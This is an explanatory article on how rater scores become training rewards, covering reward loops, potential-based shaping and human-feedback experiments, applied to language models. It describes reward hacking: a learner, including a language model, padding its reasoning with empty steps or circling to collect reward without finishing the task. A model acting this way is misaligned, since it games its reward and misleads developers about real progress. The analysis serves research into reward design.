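# Whether raters of language models reward the appearance of progress, and when models exploit it

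## How a rater's judgement becomes a training reward

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train them further with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries things, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The rules of a board game supply that score, but an essay or a half-finished proof has no such rules, so a rater has to judge it. The rater may be a person, a reward model (a second model trained to predict people's judgements) or a model judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's output).

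Raters often judge work before they know the result. Someone who reads the first half of a proof and likes it is partly predicting that the proof will succeed. Anticipatory credit is a score given now for success the rater expects later. One such score does little harm, but when training adds up many of them, a model can earn more reward by continuing to look promising than by finishing. Researchers found a version of this problem in the 1990s with much simpler learners, and they disagree about how far it carries over to language models.

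### Reward, return, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. Its usual components are a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function that assigns a number to each move, and a discount factor, γ (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on an older paper of the same name). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the policy is the model itself. The action is the next piece of text, which may be a word, a reasoning step or a whole reply, depending on how the text is divided.

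Suppose a model has worked through half of a maths problem. It will receive a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It can answer now, with a 0.6 chance of being right, or spend one step checking its work before answering, with a 0.9 chance.

The return is the sum of the rewards the model collects over the whole episode, here either 1 or 0. The value of a point in the episode is the expected return from there onwards. The value of the halfway point is 0.6 if the model always answers straight away and 0.9 if it always checks first, and no policy does better than 0.9. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of that point. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes the optimal advantage as a measure of how much an action reduces the expected return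 relative to acting optimally. It is always zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Here, checking has an optimal advantage of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and answering straight away has 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3.

These figures treat a reward as equally good whenever it arrives. The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, relaxes that. With rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the discounted return is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

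Checking delays the answer by one step, so its expected return is 0.9γ, against 0.6 for answering at once. At γ = 0.9, checking is still better, with a return of 0.81. If the task and rewards stay the same but γ falls to 0.5, checking returns only 0.45, and the best policy is to answer without checking. At γ = 0, only the very next reward counts, so checking returns nothing.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, by Knox and Stone, compares the two extremes. With γ = 1, the rewards can express a bare goal, such as −1 for every move until the goal and 0 for reaching it, and the learner may find a better route than the trainer knew. With γ = 0, the problem reduces to supervised learning, which is generally easier, but the rewards can convey only which action to take at each point, not the purpose behind it. In the maths example, a learner with γ = 0 would check its work only if a rater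 rewarded the checking itself.

### How a score enters training

Developers often ask raters to compare two outputs and then convert the choices into numbers. In the standard method, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues lay it out, a reward model assigns a number to every step of each output, and the probability that the rater prefers output 1 depends on the difference between the two totals:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(total₁ − total₂))

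If two outputs have equal total rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The method assumes that raters judge an output only by the reward it collects before it ends. If they also credit where the output seems to be heading, training builds that optimism into the rewards without separating it from what the output actually collected.

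Comparisons also do not determine the zero point of the reward. If two outputs have the same number of steps, adding 0.5 to the reward for every step leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the preference data fit both sets of rewards equally well. This shift is harmless when a developer uses a single reward for each whole response, but if the developer sums rewards over an episode of variable length, the model receives an extra 0.5 for every additional step.

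Much depends on how often the rater gives a score. In the oldest arrangement for language models, the rater scores each complete response once, and training makes responses of that kind more or less likely. This is called the bandit formulation, after the slot machine, where each pull brings one payout and doesn't affect the next. Knox and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and Sparrow, a dialogue system from DeepMind, used rewards this way even though conversations run over many turns, which in effect sets the discount factor γ to 0 between turns. Under this arrangement, padding a reply can still be rewarded, but only if it raises the single score at the end.

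A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a piece of reasoning separately, so a forty-step solution gets forty scores. The developer then has to decide whether to add them up, keep the lowest, keep the last, or reward the change from one score to the next. These choices create very different incentives, even though the rater is the same.

In a long conversation, or when an agent searches the web, edits files and tests its own code, a rater may instead score every turn, which gives a turn-level reward. The model's action at one turn affects the situation it faces at the next, and a run may contain many turns, so the developer can no longer ignore the discount factor. The developer may also use any of these scores alongside an outcome reward, which is a single reward for the final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests.

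### What happens when forecasts are added up

For example, a rater might read a three-step solution and, after each step, estimate the chance that it will end in a correct answer, giving 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.95. If a developer uses these scores as rewards without discounting (γ = 1), the solution's total reward is 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.95 = 2.15.

Suppose the model writes ten empty steps after the second one, in which it restates the problem, writes that it will proceed carefully, and copies out an equation it already has. These steps don't change the solution's chance of success, so an accurate rater gives each one 0.7, which adds 7.0 to the total reward. The model ends with 9.15 if it then writes the closing step. If it doesn't, it still has 8.2, nearly four times the total reward for the short, successful solution.

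The rater made no mistake. A score of 0.7 is a forecast of one future event, but the sum includes that forecast eleven times.

Discounting helps only if it is steep. After the second step, the model can finish for a reward of 0.95, or write one empty step and then finish for 0.7 + 0.95γ. The empty step increases the total reward when γ exceeds roughly 0.26. Adding an outcome reward of 1 for finishing raises this threshold to about 0.64, which is still low, since Knox and Stone note that the conventional choice for tasks that end at a goal is γ = 1. With γ = 1, no finishing bonus is large enough to discourage empty steps, because each one adds 0.7 and delaying the bonus doesn't reduce it. A cap on length keeps the total finite, but the best policy is then to write empty steps and finish on the last permitted step.

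A reward loop is behaviour that a learner can repeat for net positive reward without reaching the goal. Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem in their work with people who trained simple agents by hand. If future rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), repeating the loop forever earns an infinite return, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal, however large the reward for reaching it. A language model never returns to exactly the same state, because its text keeps growing, but it can repeat a kind of step that keeps earning the same score.

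In the standard historical case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. An agent learns slowly if it has to reach a distant goal by chance, so they gave it extra reward along the way. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that heading for the goal earned a reward in their first experiments, while heading in the opposite direction carried no penalty. The agent drove in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting reward whenever it approached the goal and losing none when it moved away.

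Klassen's slides illustrate the fault with a row of four positions and a goal just past the last one. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. A designer who wants faster learning adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right along the row. A move right then gives +2 and a move back still gives −1, so each round trip gains 1, and the learner gets more reward by continuing to go back and forth than by going to the goal.

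Extra reward of this sort is called shaping reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) formally defines it as reward that is added to the true reward to give the total the learner receives. The paper also gives a warning that applies to more than loops. Rewarding behaviour that is only correlated with good performance is risky, because a learner that optimises hard will sacrifice real performance to do more of that behaviour. For example, a driving system penalised for using fuel may not accelerate even when accelerating would avoid a collision.

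### Paying for changes in the score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the bicycle's fault. Attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. Whenever the learner takes an action a that leads from state s to state s′, add to the true reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The same policies are then optimal with the addition as without it. This holds for any potential that is a function of the state, even one that is a poor guide to the task, although a poor guide will not speed up learning.

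At γ = 1 a few lines of arithmetic show why loops stop paying. Let the learner go from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. The three payments are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

On a path that returns to its start, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. On any other path, only the two ends remain, and the total is Φ(last) − Φ(first), however many moves the learner made in between. This is a telescoping sum. In Klassen's row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 keep the bonus of 3 for a move right but subtract 3 for a move left. The lap that earned +1 now earns −2, the same as two moves earned before the bonus was added.

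The proof for other discount factors uses the quantity Q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which a′ stands for the next action:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Klassen presents the argument by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the original task's Bellman equation and rearranging the terms inside the expectation. The result is a Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q\*(s, a). In any given state, the same Φ(s) is subtracted from every action's value, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. The identity holds for the values of any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

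The γ in the formula keeps the learner from gaining reward by repeating a cycle. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the potential rises from 0.7 to 0.9, then falls back to 0.7. Without γ in the formula, the rewards are +0.2 and then −0.2, but the second comes a step later and is discounted to −0.198, so the learner makes a small net gain each time it repeats the cycle. With γ, the rewards are +0.191 and −0.207, and the cycle produces a net loss.

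With the rater's estimate as the potential and γ = 1, the reward for each step in the three-step solution is the change in the estimate. An empty step that leaves the estimate at 0.7 receives 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. Counting from the first score, the solution receives 0.2 and then 0.25, whether or not it includes the empty step.

| What the developer pays for | Three steps | Three steps and ten empty ones |
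|---|---|---|
| Every score, added up | 2.15 | 9.15 |
| Changes in the score, from the first score on | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The cancellation works only if the score at the end of one step is also the score at the start of the next. Suppose a developer asks the rater for a new score each time, and the rater gives the same text 0.70 as the end of one step and 0.65 as the start of the next. The model then gains 0.05 in reward even though the text hasn't changed.

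One condition of the theorem concerns how an episode ends. For γ = 1, Klassen's version assumes that every policy eventually reaches the same final state, which has a single potential and gives no further reward. A developer who rewards changes in the score and stops at the last one breaks this condition, because a solution that ends at 0.95 then earns more than one that ends at 0.6, even when both answers are wrong. The model can no longer gain from the loop, but it still gains by making its ending convincing. To satisfy the theorem, the developer has to give every finished episode the same potential, say zero, which means subtracting 0.95 at the end of the first solution, alongside the outcome reward. Counting from the first score of 0.5, a correct solution now totals 1 − 0.5 and a wrong one 0 − 0.5, whatever the rater's later scores were. Those scores affect when the model receives its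 reward, which can make learning much faster, but they don't change how good and bad solutions rank.

The guarantee therefore needs a true reward from somewhere else. Without an outcome reward, every solution in the example that starts from the same first score would get the same −0.5, and the model would have nothing to learn from. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* observes that in all shaping methods with a safety guarantee, the shaping reward is designed separately from the true reward. When a rater's score is the only reward a language model gets, as with essays or advice, there is no separate true reward, so the guarantee does not apply.

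According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the potential form is also necessary, in the sense that any other addition to the reward may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless, but adds no guidance.) Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping work to rewards without this form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result and characterises the full set of changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies. The necessity result concerns the worst case. A developer who adds up raw step scores has no guarantee that the optimal policies are preserved, but whether the model actually finds a loop depends on the task, the rater and the length of training.

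Ng and his co-authors singled out the optimal value as a potential because it makes the value function of the shaped task zero everywhere, which leaves the learner very little to work out. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that the shaped reward is then the optimal advantage. At the halfway point of the maths problem, for example, the best policy had a value of 0.9. Checking gives no immediate reward and leads to a state whose value is also 0.9, so its shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Answering straight away gives 0.6 on average and ends the episode, so its average shaped reward is 0.6 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.3. These are the same as the advantages calculated earlier. No action has an expected shaped reward above zero, so no loop can produce a positive total reward on average.

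If the only true reward is 1 for a correct result, a rater who estimates the chance of success is estimating value in this sense. That estimate works well as a potential function but badly as the reward itself. It therefore matters a lot whether raters of language models give scores that resemble values or advantages, and this is an empirical question.

### What a high score may record

In the example so far, we stipulated that every score was a forecast. A real score of 0.9 on a reasoning step comes without an explanation, and the rater may have given it for at least three reasons. The rater may expect the solution to succeed. The rater may have found the step correct, meaning that it is true and follows from what came before. Or the rater may be responding to the style of good work, such as a tidy layout, a confident tone and a remark about double-checking the result.

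Even in ordinary cases, a step can be correct, leave a high chance of success, or look like progress without doing all three. Restating the problem is correct but brings the answer no closer. An arithmetic slip is incorrect, yet the chance of success may stay high if the approach is sound and the model is likely to catch the slip later. A fluent paragraph with a heading and a numbered list may contain an error that makes the whole solution fail.

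Only expected success is anticipatory credit in the strict sense, because correctness concerns what the model has already written and style concerns the surface of the text. But scores for any of the three can produce a reward loop when a developer adds them up. A rater who gives 1 to each correct step will give a total of 10 to ten true but useless statements, which is more than the forecaster gave to ten empty ones. A rater who favours careful-sounding prose will keep rewarding it for as long as the model produces it.

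Although the three cases look similar, a more discerning rater would fix only the one in which style is rewarded. The forecast of 0.7 was already right, and the useless statements really are correct, so better judgement would not change the sum of forecasts or the sum of correctness scores. Rewarding changes in the score, rather than the score itself, ends the loop in all three cases, because the theorem allows any potential. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a model can then gain at most 1 over a whole episode, however much it writes.

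High scores on unfinished work are not enough to show that a rater gives anticipatory credit. The cleanest test compares steps that are equally correct and polished but differ only in how likely the solution is to succeed afterwards. The rater is forecasting if its scores rise with that likelihood. If well-written steps score high even when they don't make success more likely, the rater is rewarding style, which a model in training can exploit just as well.

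## The view that people reward what they expect, and learners exploit it

People who train a learner by hand often reward it for steps that look like progress. This does little harm when the learner is a person, because a child or a colleague takes the praise as advice and carries on with the task. A learner that tries to maximize its total reward may instead find a way to keep earning praise. The founding studies for this view give good evidence that learners do this, but are less clear about why people's rewards make it possible.

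### Rewarding an empty bowl

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated cook to bake a cake. The trainers could reward or punish the cook and could aim a reward at a particular object. At some point, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Since the cook had done nothing with the object, the reward made sense only as guidance to pick it up next. The learning algorithm had no way to treat rewards as guidance, so it credited the reward to the cook's latest action.

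Thomaz and Breazeal then gave trainers a separate way to direct the cook's attention to an object. In a second study, cooks trained this way learned the task in fewer trials and with fewer failures. Trainers had apparently been using the reward both to evaluate the cook's actions and to direct its attention.

A trainer who rewards an empty bowl is telling the cook what to do next, not predicting that it will succeed. The trainer can want the cook to pick up the bowl while doubting that it will ever bake the cake. The study shows that people don't only reward past behaviour, but it doesn't show that they reward success they expect.

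### The positive circuits argument

Knox and Stone began with how much people reward. They note that 16 of 18 trainers in Thomaz and Breazeal's work gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of the session, when learners usually perform worst. In their own records of 46 people who had taught an agent to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

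Most tasks let a learner return to a situation it has already been in. If rewards are mostly positive, at least one of these round trips probably has a positive total, which makes it a reward loop. Slight discounting doesn't help much. At γ = 0.99, a loop that gives an average reward of 0.5 per move is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. If one press of the reward key gives a reward of 1, the trainer would have to give the equivalent of about fifty presses at the goal to compete with the loop.

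Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the problem without naming it. Knox and Stone found that every previous algorithm for learning from human reward had discounted future rewards more steeply than usual, with factors such as 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. The one apparent exception used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

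Knox and Stone's first experiment used records from 19 people who had trained the simulated car. In this task, called mountain car, the car must drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. From each person's key presses, they built a model that predicted the reward that person would give for any action in any situation. Knox and Stone then let a learner practise on each fixed model for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors, ending any episode that reached 400 steps.

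At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top within the 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The learners with γ = 1 performed well at first, then deteriorated quickly. By the end, each collected more predicted human reward per episode than its counterpart with γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failed learners, and all five drove in circuits.

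These trainers had originally taught an agent that cared only about the next reward, so they had no chance to see a loop and correct it. In the second experiment, 42 people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The robot continually replanned as its trainer gave new rewards, so trainers could see loops and correct them. Each trainer worked with one of five discount factors throughout.

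Robots succeeded less often as the discount factor γ rose. The share that reached the water all five times differed significantly between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), although each group had only 7 to 10 trainers. At every discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any robot that did. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

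Some trainers adapted. When γ was 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had worked.

### When reaching the goal does not end the rewards

If trainers are generous, a learner that finishes the task loses out because it stops receiving reward. Knox and Stone (2014) tested a remedy in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They repeated the maze experiment, but a robot that reached the water now went straight back to the start and treated the rewards of its next run as a consequence of finishing the last one. This made the task continuing, meaning that it had no end for the learner.

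Below γ = 1, success no longer depended on the discount factor, and the group with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. The theory predicts something like this. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task, because every policy collects the extra amount at every step, but it favours policies that take longer in a task that ends.

Of the 19 far-sighted robots (γ = 0.99) that were trained successfully, 18 could also reach the water from all ten cells off the usual path. When Knox and Stone blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another way, while no robot trained with γ below 0.9 did. Setting γ to 0 prevents loops but gives up this advantage.

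The remedy worked less well for learners that could not plan so thoroughly. The maze robot updated its estimate for every cell about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a large task. A second algorithm concentrated on situations close to the current one, as many practical methods do. With this algorithm, the robot took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 with the thorough planner. Knox and Stone suspect that positive rewards made visited cells look better than unvisited ones, whose estimates started at zero, so the robot kept to the cells it had already visited. In the car task, making the task continuing improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, but performance still fell steadily as the discount factor rose above 0.7.

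Making every reward negative seems a simpler remedy because it prevents any loop from having a positive total, but it also gives the learner an incentive to end the episode as soon as possible, by whatever exit is closest. Knox and Stone built a maze with a pit closer to the start than the water, and they point out that purely negative reward would probably teach the robot to go into the pit.

### Praise as an incentive or as a message

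A team of psychologists and computer scientists led by Mark Ho offered a different explanation for the same failures. They argued that people use reward to tell the learner something, but the learner mistakenly treats it as a quantity to maximize.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives an illustration, not an experiment, in which a toddler struggles to open a box while her mother smiles and encourages her. The mother then leaves. If the child were working for smiles, she would stop, but she carries on until the box opens because she took the smile to mean that she was making progress. This is close to anticipatory credit, since the mother is responding to success that hasn't happened yet.

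The team needed an experimental task in which rewards used as incentives would look different from rewards used as messages. When a learner has only one choice to make, such as whether to press a lever, a treat works equally well as either. The two differ when the task takes several steps, because only a teacher who is setting incentives has to avoid reward loops.

In their formal model, a learner that treats feedback as a message tries to infer the behaviour its teacher has in mind. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

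P(target | history) ∝ P(target) × P(feedback₁ | action₁, target) × P(feedback₂ | action₂, target) × …

An action here includes the situation in which the learner took it. If the teacher praises the same step ten times, this learner becomes more certain that the step is right but has no reason to repeat it, whereas a learner that adds up reward can gain ten times as much as it would from being praised once.

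*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) first used this difference to test human teachers, and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported the full series of tests. Participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A dog had to follow a four-move path into a house without stepping on the four garden tiles. After each move, the participant gave feedback on a sliding scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding and praise in between.

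In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs make one move apiece, covering every possible move on the grid. The researchers then looked for round trips that would earn a dog more reward than punishment. One such trip takes three correct steps along the path, then cuts down through the garden and back to the start. The rewards and punishments for its six moves came to +1.20 on average.

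To avoid assuming that two scoldings cancel two praises, the researchers also asked participants what a dog would prefer. For example, 35 of the 39 thought it would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. When the researchers used these judgements to define a net gain, 36 of the 39 had still created at least one loop. In a follow-up with 80 people, the researchers checked whether mixing treats and words on one scale had caused the result. Loops were about equally common with a purely physical scale (36 of 40 people) and a purely verbal one (35 of 40).

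Teachers might withdraw praise once a learner knows the task. In the second set of experiments, people taught one dog that followed a fixed script of improvement over several days. They reduced their rewards for correct steps along the way, but not to zero. After two perfect days, rewards around the six-step loop still totaled +0.67 on average, and 24 of 37 people gave it a positive total. After seven perfect days, the average was +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. This last result is the weakest part of the case for persistent loops, although the researchers tested only that loop, and shorter ones may still have had positive totals.

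In each of the last three experiments, 180 people taught learners that responded to their feedback. Each learner either inferred the teacher's intention or maximised reward. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only those that inferred intentions went into the house consistently. The reward maximisers kept collecting praise on the path. They were capable of learning the task, because all of them learned it from a simulated teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden.

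The human teachers believed they would earn a bonus if their learner did well, and they could see it going back and forth. But Ho and colleagues found no sign that the teachers cut rewards for intermediate steps more when the learner was exploiting those rewards. In one experiment, the teachers gave larger rewards to learners that planned ahead, which were better at exploiting them. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child instead of a dog.

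More capable learners often did worse at the task itself. In the first two interactive experiments, people had less success with reward maximisers that planned ahead than with those that learned by trial and error. Similarly, when episodes in Knox and Stone's maze ended at the water or the pit, robots with the weaker planning algorithm were more likely to reach the water ten times, perhaps because they were worse at finding the loops.

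### Generosity or anticipation?

The experiments establish that people's feedback contains loops and that learners exploit them, but not that anticipation creates them. Knox and Stone attribute the loops to a general bias towards positive reward, and a trainer can praise too freely without forecasting anything.

Their continuing-task result favours this explanation. Removing the end of the episode cancels the effect of an amount added equally to every reward, and it largely fixed the problem for the thorough planners. It should not have helped if trainers had simply rewarded the robot more the closer it was to the water, because waiting next to the water would still have earned more than reaching it and starting again at the far end of the maze. The evidence is indirect, because the trainers in the new experiment gave fresh rewards and could have withheld them from a robot that loitered.

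But general generosity alone can't explain the loops. In the original maze experiment, half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded still produced a loop. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, feedback over all 24 moves averaged −0.03, which is almost neutral, and nearly everyone still produced a loop.

Averaging a teacher's feedback over all moves gives equal weight to moves the learner would never choose. Whether the learner can exploit the feedback depends on the total reward around a particular circuit. A teacher can be strict overall and still reward good steps more than it penalizes going back to repeat them. The rewards for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had the same fault. If the dog's teachers had given each move its optimal advantage, the correct steps would have received zero and the dog would have gained nothing from the circuit.

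So people can create loops without being lenient overall, but this doesn't show that they reward expected success. On the dog's grid, the correct next step also brings success closer, so a teacher who rewards correctness and one who rewards expected success would both praise it.

Ho and colleagues grouped their 39 participants by the pattern of their feedback and found two large clusters. In one, 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. In the other, 16 people rewarded almost any step onto the path, even a step away from the house. Only 5 of those 16 did not mention the house when describing the goal, so most had understood the task. Their pattern counts against the idea that they were forecasting success, because a step away from the house makes success more distant. They seem to have been marking which tiles were allowed.

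The best evidence that people reward in anticipation is that their rewards sometimes rose as the dog neared the house. In the eight-day version of the scripted experiment, each correct step earned about 0.06 more than the one before. The effect was small, and in the longer version it was not statistically significant. The rise could also mean that people were more pleased with a dog that had already made several correct moves.

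None of these experiments compared steps that were equally correct but had different chances of leading to success, so anticipation remains a plausible contributor to the loops, alongside generosity, praise for correct steps and the marking of permitted behaviour. Knowing which of these contribute would help predict which texts a rater will overvalue.

### From virtual dogs to paid raters

Like the people who rate text for AI developers, participants in the maze and dog experiments were paid online workers. But they were teaching a learner they could watch, whereas a rater of text often compares two finished outputs and never sees how the judgement affects the model. Such a rater has less reason to encourage a struggling learner or point to the next object it should pick up, so Thomaz and Breazeal's result seems the least likely to apply here.

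On the other hand, a rater who can't watch the learner can't notice a loop either. Some of the maze trainers saw that praise wasn't working and switched to punishment. When a developer trains a language model against a fixed reward model, nobody can notice the problem and switch in this way. Mountain car is the closest match among these experiments, because its learners practised on frozen models of their trainers. Every model failed at γ = 1.

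Whether the positive bias that Knox and Stone found in people carries over to raters of language models depends on how the raters give feedback. A trainer with one key for reward and one for punishment can give zero reward by pressing neither. Comparisons have no zero point, so a rater's general generosity doesn't affect them. But if a rater scores each step from 0 to 1, no step can receive a negative reward, so the rewards are biased upward even if the rater is severe.

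The learners differ as well. A planner in a maze of 30 cells can check every route, so it will find a loop if one exists. A language model has to come across a rewarding kind of repetition during training before it can learn to repeat it. Knox and Stone caution that changing the interface, the instructions to trainers or the task might produce qualitatively different results, and rating text changes all three.

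A learner can also repeat a loop for extra reward and still finish the task. Ho and colleagues point out that a dog allowed exactly six steps could spend two of them walking back and forth on the path and still enter the house, collecting more reward than a dog that went straight in. A developer who checked only a language model's final answers would miss the equivalent padding.

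## The view that raters judge decisions, which makes their scores safe

The dog trainers' feedback would have had no loops if it had consisted of optimal advantages, and some researchers think that people's judgements of behaviour are closer to advantages than to rewards. A rater who judges this way can look as far ahead as they like, because they use the forecast to compare a choice with its alternatives, not to reward the learner for having good prospects. On this view, loops appear only when developers add up scores that raters never meant as rewards.

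The view combines a claim about what raters do with a mathematical claim about what happens when a developer treats advantages as rewards. The mathematical claim is better supported.

### Praise that depends on the learner's habits

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge a move on its own or against what the learner usually does. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each worker that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two episodes, bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

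Participants rated each move from −50 to 50. The first move of the detour was the same for every dog, but its average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good. People praised a mediocre move when it improved on the dog's past behaviour and punished it when it didn't.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the advantage function is a good model of such feedback. Their advantage compares an action with the learner's current policy, whereas the optimal advantage compares it with the best possible action. In the earlier maths problem, a model that always answers straight away has a value of 0.6, so checking has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3. For a model that always checks, the advantage of checking is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Such praise fades as the learner adopts the behaviour, so a learner that settled into a loop would soon stop receiving praise for it.

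The ratings fit this formula only roughly. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of zero, because it is doing no better or worse than usual, yet people gave it the harshest average rating of the three. They may have been comparing the move with the shortest route, or showing impatience that the dog hadn't improved. Ho and colleagues' trainers also kept praising correct steps after their dog had performed perfectly for two days. People adjust their feedback to the learner, but they don't reliably reduce it to zero when its performance stays the same.

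MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After each action it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the trainer's feedback, α sets the size of the change, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Many standard algorithms use the same update with an estimate of the action's long-run return in place of f. COACH doesn't need to add up future feedback, because an advantage already accounts for what will follow from the action.

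One of the co-authors used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, and each took less than two minutes. An earlier algorithm, TAMER, treats feedback as a fixed quantity to predict. In one test, the trainer rewarded the TAMER robot many times in quick succession for staying still, and later rewarded it only once. The smaller reward lowered the prediction for staying still, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any reward strengthens the behaviour. The trainer was an expert who knew how the algorithm worked, so the demonstration provides little evidence about the feedback that ordinary raters give.

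The version of COACH on the robot also credits each piece of feedback to earlier actions, which is close to summing the feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, proved that a variant of COACH with discounting converges when the feedback is an advantage. They showed that crediting earlier actions does no harm in this case because, as long as the learner follows its current policy, the advantages of its future actions average zero and drop out of the sum.

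They offered a similar proof for a trainer who gives 1 for every correct action and 0 for every other. The proof assumes that a learner that keeps acting correctly collects 1s forever, but many tasks end at the goal. A learner three correct moves from the goal can earn at most 3 by finishing. If it instead alternates a correct move with a wrong move back, it earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99. Right-or-wrong feedback also judges decisions, so scores that judge decisions are safe only if their zero is in the right place.

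Advantages measured against the current policy have another weakness when the rater is frozen, as it often is in language model training. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on people's ratings of replies from an early model that rarely checks its work. The reward model may learn to give +0.3 for checking. It will still give +0.3 after the language model has learned to check every time, and summing these scores rewards the model for checking repeatedly. The optimal advantage doesn't depend on the learner's habits, so freezing it doesn't cause this problem.

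### Two models of preference

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people's comparisons reflect optimal advantages. They set this against the standard model, in which only the reward collected within a segment, or short stretch of behaviour, counts. They call that reward the segment's partial return. With logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the two models are

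Partial return: P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(total reward₁ − total reward₂)

Regret: P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

The regret of a segment is the amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones. For each action it adds V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the value of acting optimally from that point minus the value of taking this action and acting optimally afterwards. That difference is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. When every action has a predictable result, the intermediate values cancel and leave

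regret = V\*(start) − [total reward + V\*(end)]

Suppose a traveller loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two moves towards the goal, and in another it takes two moves away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each half the time. The two moves towards the goal are optimal, so their regret is 0. The two moves away have a regret of 4, because the traveller has used two moves and needs two more to get back to where it started. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the segment towards the goal about 98% of the time.

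Knox and colleagues also describe one car speeding towards a brick wall and another that escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The scraped car has lost some reward and the speeding car has lost none yet, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash. The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. If someone buys a poor-value lottery ticket and wins, partial return counts the winnings, but regret still counts the purchase as a mistake because it uses the ticket's expected value.

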